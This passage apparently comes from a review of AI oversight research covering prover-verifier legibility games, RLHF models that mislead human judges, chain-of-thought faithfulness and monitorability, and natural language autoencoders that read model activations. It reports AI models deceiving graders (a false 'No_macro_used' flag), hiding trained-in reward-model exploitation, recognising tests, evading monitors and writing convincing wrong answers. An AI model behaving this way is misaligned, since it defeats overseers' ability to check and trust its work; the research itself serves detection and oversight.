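One of OpenAI's sample problems shows how this works. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is therefore 9 and her father 45. Suppose the prover writes the same four solutions in both roles, and the verifier's scores average 1:

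| Solution | Score | Margin | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear steps, answer 45 | 3 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Clear steps with one slip, answer 36 | 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Muddled steps, answer 45 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Nonsense, answer 12 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the model gets the same penalty for a muddled solution as for nonsense, even if its answer is right. In the sneaky role, it is rewarded for the solution with one slip. The scores here are invented, but OpenAI's sample from the first round contains a real slip. The sneaky solution is correct until its last step, where it multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36.

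For the next round, the researchers add the new prover's solutions to the collection and retrain the verifier from its original starting point. After training on many such labelled slips, the verifier might give the 36 solution a score of −1. It would then have a 98% probability of ranking the right solution higher, and the sneaky prover would no longer benefit from the slip. OpenAI's sample from the third round has a different flaw. It gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first uses the wrong number from the problem, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error. The rounds continue until the sneaky role stops producing wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

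Small changes to this method made it fail. When a stricter reward rule gave a fixed penalty to any solution that did not fit the role, however convincing it was, the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning much about correctness. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not grow more robust over the rounds, and the resulting prover was accurate but hard to follow.

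### What the game gained and what it cost

By the end of training, the helpful prover had become much better at maths, but judges still checked its solutions about as accurately as they had checked the starting model's. The judges' accuracy and speed both improved from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions easier for a small model to check were also easier for people, since the reward used no human judgments.

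However, the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the prover improved half as much as the other model. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model.

By a rough calculation, the tax cancels out most of the safety gained from legibility on school maths. On 100 problems, the legible model gets 40 wrong and the other model gets 20 wrong. The near-doubling of judges' errors suggests that they are about twice as likely to pass a wrong solution from the second model. If so, about the same number of wrong answers gets past them either way. For example, with pass rates of 15% and 30%, judges would pass six wrong answers from each model. Without the tax, the legible model would get only 20 wrong,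 and judges would pass three. Legibility is worth more where developers cannot simply eliminate the mistakes through training, or where a model might produce misleading answers on purpose.

The evidence that people can check the solutions also has gaps. The main measure was the judges' overall accuracy, which does not separate overreliance from underreliance. Judges also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, but that result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or learning may have affected it. There is firmer evidence that the verifier became more robust. The researchers trained new provers purely to produce wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, and these provers generally needed more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. But no set of attacks covers every possible prover, and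 Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) argue in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that this form of the game has important theoretical limitations.

A bigger problem is that the method needs known answers during training, but people most need help checking answers when nobody knows the right ones. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would still write clearly on others, but they used only one set of problems and did not test this.

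They also suggested a way to avoid this loss of accuracy: let one model solve the problem however it likes, then have another rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee built such a system by training a solver only for correctness, then training a "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions 56.9%. A prover that Kim and Lee trained in the original way got only 22.3%, though they acknowledge that having no room to reason before writing its solution may have lowered its score. The models were small and old, and the problems were still school maths. Kim and Lee ran no test with people, so nobody has yet measured whether the translations help people check answers.

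Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution. The translator could therefore write a tidy derivation unrelated to how the solver found the answer. This is harmless in a maths problem, because a valid derivation proves the answer however it was found, but it would be a serious flaw in an explanation of why an AI system rejected a loan application.

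### When the reward is human approval

Most chatbots go through a training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is rewarded for answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes errors harder to see.

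Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice between two answers. They trained it on two kinds of predicted human ratings. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled how people had checked programs in a pilot. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

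| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, ratings for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns show overreliance, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The models' correctness barely improved. The judges made an effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model invented more plausible-looking quotations and statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people tried. In one example, its program passed all of the judge's tests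 but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the software had cut the reading passages to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) during training, when the average passage was about 5,000 tokens long, so the model usually did not have the information it needed to answer. The model that assigned the rewards was given no passage, so it could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded.

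Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, describes a rerun of the reading experiment that used general chatbot preferences. With full passages and a newer model that could reason before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward. When Chandna and colleagues left the text truncated in both places, accuracy was lower but still did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning must explain part of the difference from the original result. They did not repeat the test with human judges or rerun the other two settings, and said they would be somewhat surprised if similar flaws explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues replied that other developers also truncate text in training, and that hiding the passage imitates human raters who have no time to read it.

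The dispute is mainly about how often ordinary RLHF produces a misleading model. The finding that people accepted far more wrong answers from these particular models still holds. It is also plausible that in some real training, a model that lacks the facts writes persuasive arguments and a rater who lacks them too scores those arguments, though Chandna and colleagues are right that a careful developer would avoid this.

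### Programs that come with a proof

The programming result shows that passing a few tests is weak evidence that a program is correct. A program verifier can provide stronger evidence because it checks a property for every possible input. A programmer writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and adds annotations that help prove the program meets it. The verifier translates the program, specification and annotations into logical conditions, and an automatic solver checks whether those conditions hold.

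*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to this kind of writing, using the verifier's result as the reward. This extends checkable answers well beyond school maths, and no person has to follow the code. But if the model also writes the specification, the proof shows only that the code meets the model's own specification. For example, if a specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. Researchers have found weakened specifications in practice, so this project fixes the specification in advance and audits it.

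A person therefore still has to check something, usually a short statement of what the program should do rather than the program itself. The approach works only when someone can state the requirement exactly. No comparable verifier exists for a diagnosis or a policy recommendation.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that prover-verifier games have mostly been used to train models. It studies a different situation, in which a fallible person must verify an answer from a model that has already been trained. It also points out that a low average error on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about answers built to mislead, while a limit on false acceptance that holds for every possible argument would cover those answers too. The contractors in the study by Kirchner and colleagues provided evidence only about average error on ordinary tasks.

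### Readable reasoning that misdescribes the model

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can use this text to check the process as well as the result only if it is both legible and faithful, and training does not ensure either.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three forms of unfaithful reasoning. The model may settle on an answer right after reading the question and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing more text provides, even though the text does not describe that computation. Or the wording may carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see.

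Researchers test for the first form by planting a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when the question includes a remark that an expert favours C. The remark evidently changed the answer, so faithful reasoning should include it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used only 1% to 20% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with published weights and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. The two ranges come from different models and tests, so the higher figures don't show that models have improved.

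In Young's results, the training method predicted faithfulness better than the model's size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on correct answers alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. A model rewarded only for its final answers gets no credit for explaining accurately how it reached them, just as the model in the maths experiment got none for writing clear solutions.

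Even when the written steps affect the answer, readers may misjudge which ones matter. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took reasoning that two open models had written about simple maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each, trying to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Even on questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

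One item shows why the task is so hard. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The model wrote something else at that point when the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" was deleted. Deleting an obvious candidate, an earlier sentence that gave the same distance, changed nothing because the model could still find the distance in the problem itself.

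Text that fails this demanding test can still be useful. A reader can check whether 3 × 3 × 60 is 540 without knowing which earlier sentences led the model to write later ones. The test result matters more when an overseer reads the reasoning to find out what led the system to a decision.

### Complete reasoning that people cannot read

The opposite failure is reasoning that contains the real steps in a form people cannot follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage. Legibility is how well a reader with the user's language skills could follow the text, and coverage is how fully it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. Reasoning in a language the user does not speak could score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A high coverage score does not guarantee faithfulness, because a complete argument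 may not be the one the model used.

Davies and Bearman cite observations that leading models drift away from standard English and use words in ways people find unnatural. When OpenAI published reasoning from one case of agents misbehaving, it printed plain-language interpretations next to the original text. This drift probably has the same cause as the unintelligible maths solutions. If the reward depends only on the result, training does nothing to keep the wording in ordinary English.

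In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how much of a strong model's reasoning a weaker reader can use. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They then gave two small models increasingly long opening portions of each piece and recorded how often each small model finished the problem correctly.

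More accurate models tended to write slightly less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked eleventh of the twelve for usefulness. Its reasoning was fairly concise, and a strong model can skip steps that a weaker reader needs. But Kimi K2 Thinking did well on both measures, tying for third in accuracy, at 70%, and ranking first for usefulness, though its reasoning was long and repetitive. The readers were small language models, and nobody has repeated the experiment with people. People would plausibly show a similar pattern, since the results of the study by Kirchner and colleagues transferred to human judges, but that study covered much easier problems.

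### What developers now report

Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three publish some evidence on legibility. Google DeepMind, which uses a scale like the 0-to-4 one, describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as legible and informative, but harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Anthropic's tests keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. None of the companies reports a set of tests that covers all three forms of unfaithfulness.

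The largest change is in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The company reported that monitors, which are usually other AI models, are substantially worse at using Astra's reasoning to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that this finding rests largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning first. For those tasks, an overseer has no reasoning to read, so clearer English or more faithful text would not help.

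Developers could reward legible and faithful reasoning directly, but Davies and Bearman warn that when training penalises particular content in the reasoning, a model may stop writing it without changing the behaviour behind it. Kirchner and colleagues raised the same concern. Rewarding a clear final solution does not carry this risk. The risk is another argument for leaving the reasoning as it is and training a separate model to write the version for readers.

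Many users already see a summary of a model's reasoning rather than the original text. Roytburg and colleagues left the leading commercial models out of their study because those models' programming interfaces return only summaries. Even if a summary is easy to read, a user cannot tell what it omits or whether the original reasoning was faithful. Davies and Bearman propose giving the original text to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government testers. In a pilot in early 2026, several developers shared the original reasoning with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

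## Translating a model's internal state into English

A model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer, even when an overseer can read the original text. Another approach is to translate the model's activations into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns one activation into a few short paragraphs. Anthropic published the NLA in May 2026 and has used it in safety checks on new Claude models before release.

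### The round trip

Nobody knows the correct English translation of an activation, so developers cannot train a translator on examples of right answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead judge a translation by whether another model can use it to reconstruct the activation's numbers. They adapt two copies of the model they want to understand, called the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that description and produces an activation. The closer this activation is to the original, the more information about the original the description must have carried.

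Each activation belongs to one token and one layer of the network. The main NLAs for Claude read a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The verbalizer gets the activation without the conversation it came from.

Training minimises a quantity called the loss:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The software subtracts one list from the other number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the loss from ignoring the description and always returning the average activation, h̄:

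FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the target model produced just two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor returns (0.92, 0.39) and (0.39, 0.92), the squared error is about 0.16 for each, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.5 = 0.68. Perfect reconstruction would give 1, and always returning the average would give 0. The formula compares only the original and reconstructed activations, so an FVE of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of the statements in the descriptions are true.

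### From summaries to reinforcement learning

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. In practice, Claude summarizes the passage and guesses what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

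The next stage, reinforcement learning, no longer uses summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those with a smaller reconstruction error. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.16, 0.30 and 0.44, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write text like the first and less likely to write text like the last. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

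The loss does not depend on whether the text is readable. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The warm start, and a penalty for straying too far from the style learned during it, keep the descriptions in English. Ordinary-looking sentences could still have contained a code, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests most of the information was in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

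The descriptions also became more informative during training, though some of the gains were small. In one test, a grader used the descriptions to classify the original text, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

When Opus 4.6 gets the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentions a rabbit. This suggests that the model plans its rhyme in advance. But the verbalizer is a language model too, and might have guessed the rabbit from other information in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the idea by editing the description:

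1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, which produced two activations.
3. They subtracted the first activation from the second. The difference, Δ, points from rabbit to mouse.
4. They added Δ to the model's real activation at the line break and let the model finish the couplet.

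A setting called α controls the strength of the change:

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

At an α of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation entirely with the one reconstructed from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

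Adding an activation built from text about mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment is more convincing. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the resulting difference to the model's activation in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activation, although the edit had not inserted any odd number. However, the behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

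### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused this, since the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

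Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The model's internal state seemed to focus heavily on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained faulty examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples.

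This is a practical success, since the NLA pointed to a fault that people could then confirm, but the NLA may not have been necessary. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described four behaviours from the published case studies, including the Russian replies and the rhyme, to Claude Opus without giving the causes. Opus guessed the cause correctly every time. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the original NLA paper, so the criticism doesn't come from rivals. Still, a guess has to be checked, and the NLA's repeated references to Russian could help an investigator decide which of several guesses to check first.

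### Signs that a model suspects a test

A safety test is a poor guide to how a model will behave in real use if the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. Models sometimes write that they are suspicious, but they may suspect a test without writing it down. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its written reasoning in the published example never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

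Anthropic tested whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding and reports signs in 16% of the transcripts that Claude suspected a test, although Claude never wrote that it did. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for measuring ability, and under 1% in real claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

To get these figures, the researchers translated activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses into English descriptions, and an AI grader checked these for signs of awareness. A single sign was enough for a transcript to count, so the rates depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of containing a sign, about 26% of transcripts would count. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

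The comparisons mostly came out as expected. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic, the rate of awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. When they adjusted the model's activations towards or away from a state associated with testing, the rate rose or fell accordingly. But the NLA also missed some clear cases. On the blackmail test, its descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own writing did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Even tokens right beside a written suspicion had descriptions that did not mention it.

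The kinds of awareness counted also varied. One example, "Consistent with swebench task format", reads more like recognition of a well-known set of problems than suspicion of a safety test. The 26% is therefore less worrying than it first appears, though a model that recognises a test may still behave differently during it.

The NLA produced a more specific warning about Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. Despite instructions not to use macros in a training task, Mythos used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA's descriptions mentioned a presumed grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, but Mythos's written output contained no such reasoning. Anyone who read the code could see the false variable as evidence of deception, and the NLA added a possible motive.

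### An audit by an AI agent

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs can uncover a hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in the models that predict human ratings during RLHF, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

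The auditor could question the model and use various tools. To win, it had to discover that the model knew about these biases and was exploiting them, not just list the model's odd habits. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. Those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting activations. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, received one that included chocolate, and then found an NLA description that referred to known biases in rating models.

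The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded its reports, so the experiment did not measure how well people understand the descriptions or how often a human auditor would accept a false one. An agent can read hundreds of descriptions without tiring, while a person might interpret them better or be misled by their fluent English.

Some of the conditions also favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had found signs of the hidden motive. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention rating models, although they did mention some of the individual biases. Auditors investigating an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. When auditors could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents,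 they did well without an NLA, and adding one did not improve their results.

### Invented details

The NLA's description of the rabbit couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the conversation. Another description, of a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Such errors are common. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives Anthropic's accuracy figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA: 64% for claims about the theme of a text, 28% for claims about particular people or things, and 24% for details such as quotations. The error rate stayed roughly flat during training.

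Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the problem and work around it. They read descriptions for themes rather than details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, since true claims recur more often. They treat their findings as hypotheses to check by other means. For example, Opus 4.6 once reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, even though the researchers had rigged its calculator to return 492. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. A separate method that traces how parts of the network influence one another supported this.

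Recurrence across neighbouring activations is limited evidence that a claim is true. These activations come from nearly the same context, and the same verbalizer translates them all, so a systematic mistake would recur too. The researchers also measured accuracy only for claims about the text, which they could check. They cannot say how often the NLA is wrong about what a model believes or intends, which is what matters most in a safety investigation.

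Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also considered asking the model whether it thinks it is in a test. They prefer the NLA because a follow-up question might prompt the model to draw new conclusions, and because a deceptive model might lie. Training rewards the verbalizer for capturing the activation, so it has less incentive to repeat the lie. But they acknowledge that the verbalizer, as a full language model, could add inferences that were never in the activation.

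### Identifying an activation without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is more fundamental than occasional mistakes. A description can give the reconstructor the information it needs to pick out the right activation and still be wrong about what that activation does.

For example, a description might name the words an activation responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then state the activation's purpose, which is to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the words. Suppose the error is 0.16 with or without the purpose, and 0.17 when the purpose is replaced with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The three descriptions then receive almost the same reward, although one gives the right explanation, one gives none and one gives a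 false one. If the stated purpose does affect the reconstruction, it raises the reward whenever it brings the result closer to the original activation, whether or not it is true.

Šekrst and Geld apply the same argument to the evidence about suspected tests. The experiments show that something in the activations differs between tests and real use. That difference could be a belief that a test is under way, but it could also be a representation of artificial-sounding prompts or of a benchmark's format. They similarly read the reward experiment as showing that the edited information affects the model's choice, but not whether that information is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer.

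They agree that researchers should check descriptions by other means, but point out that this is hardest where the tool is most needed. Researchers used training data to confirm the explanation for the Russian replies, but they can't look up whether a model secretly believed it was being tested.

Zhang and Turner had already supported this argument with an experiment in July. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had the normal warm start, and the other learned from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After reinforcement learning, the first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although Claude judged 99.3% of the second one's claims implausible. Reinforcement learning also reduced the normal NLA's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

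This is partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. The final paragraph of a description covers that last word and carries most of the information for reconstruction. An NLA trained to write only this paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. Training removed text that was useless for reconstruction, but false statements related to the passage survived. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

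*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. With Anthropic's released NLA for the same Qwen model, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims had a detectable effect. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the test detected that topic only 28% of the time. Correcting for these misses would raise the share to only about 7%.

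These experiments used a small, dated model, and the Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more accurate claims. But its FVE is 0.61, lower than either NLA's in Zhang and Turner's experiment, so a high FVE does not guarantee accuracy. The descriptions do seem good at identifying what an activation is about. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations as in king − man + woman. At the most informative token, the descriptions included the expected word, such as "queen", 80% to 87% of the time, and almost never included the subtracted word. This supports Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' advice to read the descriptions for themes, but identifying a theme does not explain what the model does with it.

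### Predicting what a model will do

A correct explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model would do in slightly different circumstances. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with thousands of experiments on ordinary behaviour. In one, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that generates random numbers because of the names of its parameters. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

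An AI predictor read each conversation and estimated whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the target model's behaviour. Some predictors could also use an NLA to describe activations in English, at up to 32 tokens at a time. They did no better than predictors that had only the conversation, across two target models and predictors from three companies. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the change targeted and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

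This makes the audit result harder to generalise. A secret that researchers have trained into a model tends to show up in the descriptions as something odd that is absent from the conversation, while the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, along with many other things the descriptions mention. Karvonen and colleagues concede that their test covers only behaviour that anyone could investigate by changing the prompt. NLAs might do better on hidden beliefs, but their poor results on questions with known answers are a reason to trust them less when the answer is unknown.

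### Attempts at repair

Several groups tried to make such translations more reliable in 2026. Lek, Xia and colleagues changed the reward used to train NLAs in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026). They first checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the NLAs' claims. When they retrained NLAs with Anthropic's method, the share of contradicted or unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved.

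They argue that the original method also fails to reward some useful descriptions. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description narrows this to left or right. If the reconstructor guesses that the activation points right, its squared error is either 0 or 4 with the description, and 0, 4, 2 or 2 without it. The average is 2 in both cases, so the description doesn't increase the reward. Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the blur. If the blurred copy leaves it unclear whether the activation points right or up, the same description helps by ruling out up.

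| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: original method | Flow-NLA | Accuracy in classifying the text: original method | Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer false or unsupported claims and remained about as useful for classification, but most of its claims still lacked support. An AI judge compared the claims only with the source text, so it may have counted some correct statements about what the model expected to come next as unsupported. The new reward also does not depend on whether the claims are true, so Šekrst and Geld's objection still applies.

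Dingeto changed the target model instead. His method, RECAP, adds simple detectors during training, which push the model to keep chosen information easy to read from its activations. A separate detector can then check what the verbalizer writes. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, this detector scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. When Dingeto altered descriptions to include false claims while still allowing the activations to be reconstructed well, the detector scored 95% with RECAP and no better than chance without it. The verbalizer still stated the chosen information correctly less than half the time. Developers must also decide in advance what to make readable. In this experiment that was only the presence of particular words, and a belief or an intention would be much harder to specify.

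In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) built a system, AVPO, that reconstructs the text the target model had read instead of describing the activation directly. A separate model then answers questions using only that reconstruction. They trained AVPO to prefer reconstructions that preserved the gist, the details, and names and numbers. It beat the strongest competing method by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about the gist and 9.3 on questions about details, and it invented patients' names far less often in clinical summaries. However, the main comparison did not include an NLA, and the texts were at most 64 tokens long. An overseer usually has the original text already, so recovering it more accurately is useful mainly as a check on the translator and does not show what the model concluded from the text.

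Šekrst and Geld propose a check that would need no new training method. Software would edit one claim in a description and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the output barely changed, the software would mark the claim as unverified. Otherwise, it would apply the difference to the target model, as in the mouse experiment, and check whether the model behaved as the claim implies. They also want descriptions to separate what an activation is about from what it supposedly does, and to come with a known error rate. They have not tested the proposal. The mouse edit worked only half the time, so a failed check would not prove a claim false.

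### Cost and access

An NLA takes a lot of computing power to train and is slow to use. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on two machines with eight high-end Nvidia chips each. Developers do not have to repeat this for every new version of a model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that Anthropic's released NLAs still worked on lightly retrained versions of the same models, and that quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model.

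Each translation is about 500 tokens long, so translating every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, which agents often produce. Investigators therefore have to choose which parts to translate, and cannot use the tool to monitor everything a model does as it works.

Anthropic has released its code and NLAs for four open models, which have 7 billion to 70 billion adjustable numbers, and anyone can try the tool on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring neural networks. Outside researchers have found new uses for it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took models that had learned to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from theirs, and translated the difference. This revealed the word for most of the models. The approach was worse than the best existing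 methods at detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow topics such as bad medical advice.

Using an NLA requires access to a model's activations, which the developers of leading commercial models do not give their customers. Only those developers and any outsiders they grant access to can use an NLA on these models.

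## Teaching people the concepts a model uses

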